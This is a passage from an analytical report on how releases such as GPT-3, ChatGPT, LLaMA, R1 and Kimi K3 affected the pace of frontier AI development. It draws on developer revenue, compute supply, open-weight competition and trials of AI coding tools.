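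Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up its imitators, ahead of donated computing power and open-source training software. Most of the excitement came after people with access began posting GPT-3's outputs on Twitter, not when the paper appeared. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to build such a model, but they had not known how useful it would be or how predictably language models improve with size.

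The time this knowledge saved them is hard to estimate. Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that the Gopher team began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up this work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 18 months. He could not tell whether the paper, the publicity or inside knowledge caused the speed-up.

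Cottier also estimated that GPT-3 arrived 11 months earlier than experts would have expected, but this figure is a weighted average of three very different estimates. The average trend in training computation implied that GPT-3 was 25 months early, a version of the trend that allowed for unusually large models implied 2 months, and one researcher's remark implied 12 months.

Open weights had much less effect on the leaders. When OPT-175B came out, Google and DeepMind had already built better models than GPT-3, so Cottier thinks the shared weights probably did little to speed up the development of more advanced models. He also estimates that if OpenAI had published GPT-3's training code, it would have saved EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that was trying to copy the model, about two months, but Meta only two weeks.

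Some governments funded imitations of GPT-3. French research agencies provided €3 million of computing time to train BLOOM, and state-backed Chinese laboratories supported several large models. But Cottier still considered access to computing power the main obstacle to building such models. He was 85 per cent confident that in the two years after GPT-3's release, no university, volunteer group or state laboratory had built a comparable model without a company's help.

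### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The model behind it was only slightly better than one OpenAI had begun selling to programmers a few days earlier, but ChatGPT was free and anyone could use it by typing into a text box. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

In January 2022, Google described its chatbot model, LaMDA, but did not release it. A former Google engineer told Cottier that ethical concerns were the main reason, and that her managers worried about such models falling into the wrong hands. In February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA. Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine the same week. Google had been holding back and then stopped, as formal models predict a cautious company will do under pressure. But Google already had the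 model, so Bard's launch did not itself advance the frontier.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 but had finished training it the previous August, before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT's success could therefore have affected only GPT-4's launch date.

ChatGPT's longer-term effects came through people and money. *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (Movva, Balachandar and colleagues, 2023) analysed 16,979 papers and found that half of all first authors in 2023 were new to research on language models. Not all of them worked on making models more capable, since language-model papers in computers and society increased twentyfold. The count also cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from the effects of GPT-4 and the open models released that year.

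Governments paid attention too. Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in the spring of 2023. That November, the UK hosted the first international summit on AI safety and announced the institute that became AISI. If ChatGPT had come out later, some of this safety work would probably have started later too.

### Meta's LLaMA

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers on request. Within about a week, someone had posted them online for anyone to download. In March, a Stanford team fine-tuned the smallest model on 52,000 outputs from one of OpenAI's models and got a passable assistant, Alpaca, for less than $600. The team needed both Meta's weights and OpenAI's paid service, which generated the training data.

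LLaMA mainly helped people outside the leading companies. Habibi's finding that research activity rose after the release fits this. The leaders had little to learn from the weights, because GPT-4 came out less than three weeks after LLaMA and was far more capable. In an internal Google memo that leaked in May 2023, an engineer warned that open models were eroding the company's advantage. The memo shows that LLaMA worried at least one person at Google, but not that Google trained its next model any sooner. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta to ask how LLaMA's weights had leaked. Meta nevertheless released Llama 2 more openly in July, under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

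Meta later became less open. According to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reported by the Japanese technology site @IT, Meta published Llama 2's weights the day it announced the model, took 96 days for Llama 3.1, and never published those of its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth. Its newer model, Muse Spark, is closed. RedMonk found that developers in general now wait longer after announcing a model to publish its weights, and that their reasons for waiting have shifted from safety reviews towards commercial ones.

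### DeepSeek's R1

According to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*, after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, its app briefly overtook ChatGPT as the most popular in Apple's App Store, and Nvidia's share price fell by almost 20 per cent. President Trump described the release as a wake-up call for American industry, and Italy blocked the app.

The release of R1 prompted the clearest public statement by a leading developer that it would bring work forward. A week later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised R1 on X, called it invigorating to have a new competitor, and wrote that "we will pull up some releases". He did not say which ones or by how much. OpenAI launched the reasoning model o3-mini on 31 January, days after his statement, but it had announced in December that it planned to do so around the end of January. The launch is therefore poor evidence that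 OpenAI changed its schedule.

Altman was also talking about releases rather than research. If OpenAI launched a finished model early, its researchers already had that model. His statement does not show that OpenAI put more people or computing power into training its next model.

There is stronger evidence that R1 led other companies to publish weights. Understanding AI credits it with reviving open-weight development in China, where Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai soon became leading open-weight developers. OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, and IBM, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also released new open models that year. None of these American models matched the best Chinese ones. R1 therefore probably increased the number of companies close behind the leaders, whether or not it changed the leaders' pace.

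### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. NDTV reported that within hours it became the first Chinese model to top the coding leaderboard run by Arena, a company that ranks AI models. Less than two days later, Moonshot paused new subscriptions because it was running out of computing power. Such a shortage gives a company a reason to buy more chips, but it also leaves fewer for training its next model.

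US officials treated K3 as a threat. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model and suggested that the company had evaded US export controls on Nvidia's chips (The Straits Times, *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge*, 2026). The Commerce Department was already investigating how Chinese companies had used such chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disputed the White House's account (Stan, *White House*, 2026).

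The proposed restrictions went well beyond Moonshot. Citing the New York Times, The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* lists sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with them. Officials also discussed which models federal agencies should be allowed to use. Axios reported that parts of the administration had tried to impose de facto bans on foreign open models before K3, according to Zhang (2026), *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

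American companies had a lot to lose from a ban. By the first week of July, before K3's launch, Chinese models accounted for 63 per cent of the tokens that businesses used through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models. Their share had been 4.5 per cent at the start of 2025, according to @IT. OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch models, so these figures overstate the Chinese share of the whole market, but they show how quickly cheap alternatives can attract users. On 22 July, 179 start-ups wrote to the administration that denying them foreign models would entrench the largest American companies.

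Much larger companies signed a second letter opposing restrictions on open models, which Huang published on X. @IT lists Microsoft, IBM, Dell, Hugging Face, the French developer Mistral and the Linux Foundation among the signatories. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were missing at first. Google and OpenAI signed a day later, and 235 companies had signed by the end of that weekend. The Decoder instead reports more than 230 members for an alliance that Nvidia launched for open security tools, so one of the two publications may have confused the letter with the alliance.

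The large companies argued that open models speed up innovation and help people defend against cyberattacks. People who worry about losing time for safety research also assume that open models speed up innovation, but they see this as a problem. The companies' argument is weak evidence for that assumption, because they wanted to influence policy and many of them profit from open models. Nvidia sells chips to companies that train or run them, and Google and Alibaba use them to attract customers to their cloud services. OpenAI and Anthropic also had financial reasons when they pressed for restrictions, since both were preparing to sell shares to the public and would earn more with fewer cheap competitors.

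The administration backed down for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, argued that K3 showed the US could not risk slowing down AI with excessive regulation. An open release can thus reduce the time for safety research even if no company trains a model sooner, because governments become less willing to require precautions. In their coverage of the reaction to K3, NDTV and The Decoder do not name any model that an American developer moved to an earlier date.

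### Putting a number on ChatGPT's effect

In January 2023, two people who worried about advanced AI tried to estimate how much sooner it would arrive because of ChatGPT. They had first argued about *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to favor the kinds of answers people rate highly. Paul Christiano had helped develop RLHF at OpenAI and defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He guessed that his work there from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

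Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF had made ChatGPT possible and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He thought its effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. To check whether this was plausible, he made four guesses:

1. Total investment in AI in 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion.
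2. Such totals vary by about half from year to year, or $100 billion to $250 billion.
3. Half of that variation, $50 billion to $125 billion, depends on which products succeed.
4. ChatGPT was by far the biggest AI product in years, so it could easily account for the 8 to 20 per cent of this amount that $10 billion represents.

Christiano objected that Habryka's method would credit each of many events with billions of dollars of investment, so that together they would explain far more than the total variation. The same money could also be attributed to the existence of OpenAI, Google's leadership, the original GPT-3 or the invention of the transformer (the design behind modern language models). He later admitted that this objection was weaker than it looked, because it added up the effects of independent causes when it should have added their variances. If investment typically varies by $100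 billion, there is room for 100 independent causes with effects of $10 billion each, since 100 × 10² = 100².

His other objection was that ChatGPT moved investment forward by a few months rather than creating it. People had underestimated language models, he argued, and would have found out sooner or later, probably when GPT-4 came out. He wrote that it would be more reasonable to ask how much investment ChatGPT moved forward, and by how long.

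Christiano accepted, however, that $10 billion would be a rise of 2 to 5 per cent under Habryka's broad definition of investment. He guessed that such a rise would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He put the total effect of the release at one to four weeks.

Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks and gave three reasons for the difference. He thought the extra money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does, so he counted each dollar as three to five times as important. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much fiercer, and he expected the first increase in investment to lead to others. Neither measured these quantities, and Habryka called his multiplier a guess.

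### Working out the shift in dates

A simple formula shows what each estimate requires. Let R be today's effective research input, meaning money and labour adjusted for how much they contribute to AGI, and suppose that it grows at a continuous rate g. If AGI arrives when the input reaches a fixed threshold T, it arrives after

t = ln(T/R) / g

Now suppose that a release permanently raises the input by a proportion d. R becomes (1 + d)R, and AGI arrives earlier by

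ln(1 + d) / g

If the input doubles every year, g is ln 2, or about 0.69. A 2 per cent rise in the input then brings AGI forward by about 1.5 weeks, and a 5 per cent rise by about 3.7 weeks. The distance to the threshold does not matter, because the higher input stays the same number of weeks ahead of where it would have been. Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks for the same rises would require the input to roughly triple each year, which is reasonable if the input includes better methods as well as more money.

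Habryka's multiplier turns a rise of 2 to 5 per cent into one of 6 to 25 per cent. With yearly doubling, that gives 4 to 17 weeks, which covers his whole estimate. The total he started from matters just as much. Another commenter thought $50 billion was more realistic for the big technology companies' AI investment in 2023. Adding $10 billion to that total would be a 20 per cent rise, which would bring AGI forward by almost 14 weeks without any multiplier.

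A release has a much larger effect if it makes research input grow faster. Suppose research input doubles every year and the threshold is five doublings away, so that AGI would arrive in five years. If growth becomes 10 per cent faster and stays that way, AGI would arrive in 5 / 1.1 = 4.55 years, about 5.5 months sooner. With ten doublings left, the same change would make it arrive about 11 months sooner.

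The table shows how large a change each estimate would require, assuming yearly doubling and a threshold five doublings away. The last row is one commenter's guess about the effect of Anthropic's existence, not of ChatGPT's release.

| Estimate | AGI arrives earlier by | Lasting rise in input needed | Or lasting increase in growth rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, extra investment | 1–2 weeks | 1–3% | 0.4–0.8% |
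| Christiano, whole release | 1–4 weeks | 1–5% | 0.4–1.6% |
| Habryka, whole release | 8–16 weeks | 11–24% | 3–7% |
| One commenter, Anthropic's existence | 3–5 months | 19–33% | 5–9% |

The dispute is over which of the last two columns describes what happened. Habryka's estimate looks high if ChatGPT caused a single increase in investment, because that increase would have to exceed a tenth of all effective research input and never fade. His estimate looks modest if ChatGPT started a race in which Google and Microsoft kept responding to each other, because the growth rate would only have to be 3 to 7 per cent higher. Christiano thinks investors would soon have learned the same thing from GPT-4, which implies a gain that stops growing after a few months rather than a lasting race.

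A temporary increase in spending brings AGI forward even less than a lasting one. Suppose progress depends on total spending to date, and ChatGPT added 5 per cent to one year's spending and nothing afterwards. If AGI arrives after annual spending has doubled five times, the world will by then be spending 32 times as fast. It would take less than a day to spend that extra amount, so AGI would arrive less than a day earlier. The increase has a larger effect only if it leads to more spending or to discoveries that would otherwise have come later.

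The commenter who made the guess about Anthropic argued that very few companies were close to OpenAI in 2023. In the commenter's view, without Anthropic, OpenAI could have waited longer before launching ChatGPT and GPT-4, and then felt less pressure to add new features. The commenter also thought that each month's head start would compound, because earlier products would attract money and talent, and AI would begin to help with AI research.

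The post's author replied that it is a big leap from a product arriving some months early to transformative AI arriving equally early. He said the companies that mattered most already had enough money to work at nearly full speed between ChatGPT and GPT-4. He also suggested two ways investment might respond. If money and talent take time to arrive once people are excited, an earlier launch brings them in earlier, and that head start lasts. If investors respond to how capable the best visible model is, ChatGPT's launch date mattered little as long as GPT-4 came out when it did. He expected the actual response to fall between these two.

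This objection is convincing when another launch soon replaces the first, as GPT-4 did three and a half months after ChatGPT. It is less convincing for GPT-3, because Cottier thinks DeepMind and Google gained six months of research. Even then, AGI would arrive a full six months sooner only if nothing else, such as the supply of chips, would have delayed the companies later.

### Whether an early release avoids a later jump

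Christiano also questioned the value of delay. He argued that if developers hold back useful methods, people underestimate AI for longer, and progress becomes faster and more abrupt when they realise their mistake. He would rather transformative AI came from a $10 billion training run than a $1 billion one, partly because a developer spending less has more room to scale up suddenly. He also believed most of the effective safety research will happen once researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous. He expected these effects to cancel most, but not all, of the benefit of a slowdown.

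The argument depends on how fast research input grows after a delayed release. Suppose input starts at 1 and doubles every year after an early release. If the release comes a year late, input stays at 1 for that year. It may then grow 2.8-fold a year until it catches up, because investors hurry to make up for lost time, or it may double each year, as it would have after an early release.

| Year | Early release | Late release, with catching up | Late release, without catching up |
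|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 16 |

Suppose AGI arrives when the input reaches level 16, and safety researchers need models at level 4 or above to do their most useful work. An early release gives them two years between those levels. If the release is late and the industry catches up, AGI still arrives in year 4, but the useful period shrinks to 20 months. If the industry does not catch up, AGI arrives a year later and the useful period is still two years. In that case, the delay helps only with research that does not need advanced models.

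Whether an industry can catch up depends on what was holding it back. With enough money, it can quickly buy chips that already exist, but it cannot so easily make up for lost serial time. In a separate discussion of OpenAI's record, one commenter compared two extreme cases. If the falling price of computing alone decides when AGI arrives, OpenAI's early models gave the world a warning and something to study without using up any time. If new ideas decide it, OpenAI used up serial time by having them sooner. The commenter thought the second case was closer to the truth and guessed that without OpenAI, nobody would have built anything like ChatGPT for another three to seven years.

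That guess is hard to reconcile with Cottier's more careful estimate. He thought that if OpenAI had not published its papers, someone else would have developed a model as capable as GPT-3, or discovered the scaling laws behind it, in about six months, and in 18 months at most. Building a popular chatbot took further steps, but Google had already built LaMDA by January 2022.

Another participant replied that most safety research before language models had produced nothing useful, because researchers had imagined AI that worked very differently. If so, getting language models earlier would bring forward both the start of useful safety research and the arrival of AGI. If both move by the same amount, safety researchers have less time before AGI but just as long to work with relevant systems. The argument does not hold for researchers whose work does not depend on having such systems, or for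 governments, which may need years to pass a law however capable current models are.

GPT-3 is the strongest historical case for Christiano's argument. DeepMind and Google had everything they needed except the knowledge that scaling would pay off, so if OpenAI had said nothing, their unused capacity would have kept growing until someone found out. R1 and K3 came out when the leading developers already believed in large models and were spending heavily on them. Much less capacity was unused by then, so an early release had a smaller later jump to prevent.

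## Records of revenue, computing power and AI-assisted research

Habryka and Christiano had to guess how much money ChatGPT brought into AI. Some of the leading developers' financial accounts have since become public, so researchers can now trace how revenue from customers pays for chips and how those chips are used for research. Commercial AI can also speed up progress more directly, when developers use their own models to help build the next ones.

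### What the leading developers earn

Anthropic has the better public record, because it filed a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts revenue for the third quarter alone at $16.96 billion. US rules require an audit of the annual accounts in a prospectus but allow unaudited figures for part of a year, so the 2026 figures are slightly less reliable.

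OpenAI is still private, but the journalist Ed Zitron made its audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. They show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. For 2026 there are only reports from unnamed people who have seen the figures. One report put third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, nearly 50 per cent more than in the second quarter (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026).

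Companies prefer to report annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. These figures can be badly wrong. In late September, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Mills, 2026) relied on unnamed sources for its figure. But in December, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026) put annualised revenue at $50 billion for the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. The lower figure is easier to believe, because sales of $10 billion in a quarter amount to $40 billion a year. A fast-growing company could have ended that quarter at a rate of $50 billion, but is unlikely to have reached $70 billion.

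### How much of the spending customers pay for

Revenue shows that people want AI products, but not that their money pays for research. The table compares each company's revenue with its operating costs (revenue plus operating loss).

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating costs | Share of costs covered by sales | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | $0.39 billion | $3.4 billion | 11% | Prospectus |
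| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $12.7 billion | 36% | Prospectus |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34.0 billion | 38% | Leaked audited accounts |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion | 96% | Prospectus |
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | 97% | Amended prospectus |
| OpenAI, July–September 2026 | $10.0 billion | $20.9 billion | 48% | Unnamed sources |

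OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss of $10.9 billion comes from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The table leaves out Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of that loss, $72.4 billion, was a non-cash accounting charge, recorded because the notes that investors can exchange for Anthropic's shares rose in value as the company did.

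The table overstates how much customers contributed to research in 2025, because it does not subtract the cost of serving them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and that about half of its 2025 computing power served users. This implies that serving them cost about $8 billion. Subtracting that from revenue leaves about $5 billion, less than a fifth of the company's other $26 billion of costs. Even this overstates the contribution, since selling a product also requires staff and marketing.

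Anthropic was in a similar position. Epoch AI estimated, from projections that leaked in December 2025, that the company spent $2.7 billion that year on running models for customers and $4.1 billion on training. By that estimate, Anthropic had less than $2 billion of revenue left after running its models, so investors paid for more than half of the training.

The claim that AI sales pay for frontier research was mostly false of these two companies in 2025, but it became largely true of at least one of them, Anthropic, in 2026. In the first half of that year, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing power and infrastructure, or 55 per cent of revenue, down from 201 per cent a year earlier, according to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Revenue therefore covered all of Anthropic's computing, including its research, and left more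 than $7 billion for staff and other costs. Its operations also brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026).

Both companies have promised to spend far more than they earn. By November Anthropic had committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. It owes $69.8 billion of that within a year, slightly more than it would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $107.3 billion by selling shares in November, so it can meet the early payments. The later ones depend on sales it has not yet made. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has said that if growth arrives a year later than he expects, "then you go bankrupt" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026)). OpenAI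 has about $750 billion of such commitments by the end of the decade, and its revenue covers a much smaller share of its costs than Anthropic's does.

### Spending that might have come anyway

The 2025 losses show that investors funded laboratories ahead of sales, based on what they thought AI would become. But investors fund a laboratory because they expect it to sell something, so the losses don't show that the money would have come without commercial products.

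The strongest sign that products attracted money is the growth in computing power in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI calculates that the computing power of the AI chips added each quarter was then growing about sixfold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023. But Nvidia had also just released a much better chip, the H100, which would have sold well to cloud companies anyway, so the growth reflects both a popular product and new hardware.

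Much of the world's AI hardware also belongs to companies that do not need AI sales to pay for it. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta can buy chips with profits from shops, software and advertising. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The five best-supplied frontier developers together used about 3.5 times as much as OpenAI, which would be between a third and a half of the total.

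In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. A company that can cover its capital spending with that cash can keep building even if AI is unprofitable. Once spending exceeds it, the company has to draw on savings or raise money from lenders or shareholders, who will want to see customers. If Epoch's projection held, AI spending now depends more on product sales than at any time since the boom began.

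Adding up the announced sums overstates the amount of outside money. Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and is due to receive at least $110 billion. A dollar that buys chips only once can be counted three times, as Google's investment, Anthropic's spending on computing and Google's revenue.

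The formula used earlier for ChatGPT converts a loss of money into a delay. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025. At that rate, losing a fifth of its computing power sets a company back about two months, since ln(1/0.8)/ln 4 is 0.16 years, and losing half sets it back six months. If product sales, and the investors they attracted, account for between a fifth and a half of OpenAI's computing power, they put the company two to six months ahead of where it would otherwise be. The range of a fifth to a half is an assumption, because nobody has measured how much investors would have put into an OpenAI that sold nothing. The frontier would also have been delayed by less than OpenAI was if Google, which had its own money, had kept going.

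### Limits on chips, memory and power

Extra money speeds up AI only if there is more to buy with it. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of the fast memory that AI chips need, and new factories take years to build. If the supply of finished chips cannot grow and buyers spend 20 per cent more in total, they get the same number of chips at a 20 per cent higher price.

Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for additional computing capacity on Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and will receive it between 2028 and 2031. A successful product launch in 2026 can therefore take two to five years to lead to more computing power, too late to affect systems that arrive sooner.

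The supply of computing power is growing, however. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the computing power it shipped in the second. It shipped 65 per cent more chips and moved to more powerful ones. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

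Better chips also loosen the limit that electricity puts on computing power. OpenAI has disclosed that its computing drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that its computing power on those dates was equivalent to 103,000, 386,000 and about 1.7 million H100s. Each megawatt supported about 515 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 917 at the end of 2025. At that rate, OpenAI could have increased its computing power by about a third each year without more electricity, by replacing old chips with new ones. Epoch derives the computing power partly from the electricity figures, so this improvement reflects its assumptions about which chips OpenAI used.

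These supply limits restrict the world's total computing power more than they restrict one rich laboratory. A company that uses an eighth of all AI computing can double its share by outbidding other buyers, even in a year when chip production does not grow. Rising sales at a frontier laboratory may therefore shift chips from ordinary business uses to frontier research. As a result, supply limits slow progress toward superintelligence less than the world total suggests.

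The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, while customers were asking for more than it could supply.

### From computing power to stronger models

Customers and researchers compete for the same chips. At OpenAI, selling a product took chips away from research in the short run but left research with more of them within a year. The company gave research a smaller share of its computing power in 2025, when the split was about even, than in 2024. But half of its capacity at the end of 2025 was more than twice its entire capacity a year earlier.

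Only a small part of research computing goes into training the models that the public sees. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate the share at about 10 per cent for OpenAI in 2024, 12 per cent for Z.ai and 23 per cent for MiniMax in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The rest goes to experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. If OpenAI's split was similar in 2025, about 5 cents of each dollar it spent on computing overall went into final training runs. Experiments also contribute to progress by showing developers which methods work, but the effect of spending more on them is harder to predict than the effect of a larger training run.

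More computing power does not reliably produce a better model either. The following are Epoch's estimates for December 2025, in H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
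| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Anthropic had about two thirds as much computing power as OpenAI, yet its Claude Fable 5 scored as high on the ECI in June 2026 as anything OpenAI had released by then. Meta had nearly as much as Anthropic and set no records on the index in that period. A laboratory needs a great deal of computing power to compete, but its methods and choices also make a large difference, and revenue improves those less directly than it increases computing power.

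Epoch's estimates for each laboratory end in December 2025, and there is no public estimate of the computation used to train any closed frontier model of 2026. Anthropic's prospectus gives a single total for computing and infrastructure, without separating training from serving customers. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold in a year and its models improved, but the public records are not enough to determine how much of the improvement the extra revenue paid for.

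### Open models take much of the use and little of the money

Open-weight models may slow this process by taking customers from the companies that pay for frontier research. Business Standard reports that between May and September 2025, open models accounted for about a fifth of the activity on a platform that Mozilla studied but only about 4 per cent of the revenue. Closed models cost nearly six times as much per request for broadly similar quality.

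These shares put an upper limit on the revenue closed developers lost directly to open models. Suppose customers paid $100 for 100 requests. Open models handled 20 requests for $4, and closed models handled 80 for $96, or $1.20 each. If all the open-model users had paid the closed price instead, closed developers would have earned $24 more, for a total of $120. So open models cost them at most a fifth of their potential revenue. The true loss was probably much smaller, since many people who will pay 20 cents for an answer will not pay $1.20.

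The indirect loss may be larger, because closed developers may cut prices to keep their customers. In this example, each 10 per cent cut costs them $9.60. Mozilla found that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years, and attributed much of the fall to Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek. Better chips, more efficient models and competition among closed developers would also have lowered that price. The price of an old capability also matters little to a company that earns most of its money from its newest model.

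Anyone may host an open model, so its price stays close to the cost of running it. DeepSeek charges $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model, and the cheapest outside host charges $0.18, according to Hindustan Times. The outside host did not have to pay for training. Developers of open models therefore struggle to recover their research costs from sales, and few could fund a frontier training run from that revenue.

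So far there is little sign that open models have taken revenue from the closed developers. On OpenRouter, use of Chinese models tripled between May and June 2026, but use of American models also rose by two thirds. Anthropic earned more than twice as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025, while open models were more popular than ever. Its growth slowed to 47 per cent in the third quarter, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, but OpenAI's growth sped up that quarter after it cut prices and launched new models. Customers switching to OpenAI would explain Anthropic's slowdown at least as well as customers switching to Moonshot.

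OpenAI's sales jumped after it launched GPT-6 in September, then hardly grew in October and November. People familiar with the company blamed the slowdown on the weak reception of GPT-6.2. This supports the idea that a developer earns money mainly for what its newest model adds, and must keep improving its models to keep earning. However, the evidence covers only one company over a few months, and it is unclear from the reports whether customers left for closed rivals, chose open models or just spent less.

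Mozilla estimates that businesses could save $24.8 billion a year by moving suitable work to cheaper open models. That is about half of what OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026, and most of it would come out of closed developers' revenue. If businesses switched over a year or two, frontier training could slow noticeably, but they have been slow to switch. Only 51 per cent of organisations that adopt open models get them into regular use, compared with 63 per cent for closed models, a difference Mozilla attributes to missing tools and a lack of trust.

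### Whether competitors divide the available capital

More competition may also slow progress at the frontier, because the laboratories divide the available money and chips among themselves. Each has to pay for its own experiments, many of which probably repeat what its rivals have already tried in secret.

The five laboratories together had the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch's figures. A single laboratory with all of them would have had 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI, a lead of about 11 months at OpenAI's rate of growth. If competition only divided a fixed supply, it would therefore have delayed the largest possible training run by about that long.

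The supply of money is not fixed, though. SpaceX raised $85.7 billion by selling shares in June 2026, and Anthropic raised $107.3 billion that November. Investors who wanted a share of AI could put money into several companies. One laboratory without rivals would probably not have raised as much or felt the same need to spend it. Chip makers would also have built fewer factories for a single customer who could dictate the price.

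There are signs that investment capital for AI is limited. OpenAI recently reduced the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it sought, and postponed its share sale until 2027. Its slow sales are an obvious reason for investors' caution, but its closest rival had also just asked them to buy the largest share offering in history. If capital becomes scarce, an additional competitor will take more of it from the others than it adds to the total, which will strengthen the argument that competition slows frontier AI development.

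### Trials of AI coding tools

Commercial AI could also speed up AI progress without extra money, by helping researchers write and test software faster. Each improvement in AI could then help produce the next. To establish that the tools make people faster, researchers need to compare output with and without them, since people are poor judges of their own speed.

METR ran a randomised trial of this kind in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random for each one whether they could use AI. Most of them used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Beforehand, they expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent. They took 19 per cent longer with it, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. Afterwards, they still believed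 it had cut their working time by 20 per cent.

The trial is good evidence that people can misjudge whether AI helps or hinders them, as well as how much. But it is poor evidence about AI research in late 2026, because the programmers knew their projects extremely well, which left the AI less to contribute, and the models they used had time horizons of about an hour.

METR's follow-up shows that such results go out of date quickly and have become hard to replace. In results published in February 2026, programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less. Both intervals included the possibility of no effect. But many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Some declined to join, and others held back the tasks on which they most wanted its help. This left the tasks on which AI mattered least, so the trial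 probably understated the benefit. METR concluded that it needed a different design.

Even a large saving on programming speeds up research by less than one might expect, because research has other parts. If a fraction s of the work goes k times as fast, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If programming takes up 60 per cent of a researcher's time and AI makes it three times as fast, the researcher works 1.67 times as fast overall. Even if AI makes programming instantaneous, the researcher works only 2.5 times as fast, because the other 40 per cent of the work is choosing questions, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. For a larger gain, AI has to take over those parts as well.

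### AI-assisted research inside the laboratories

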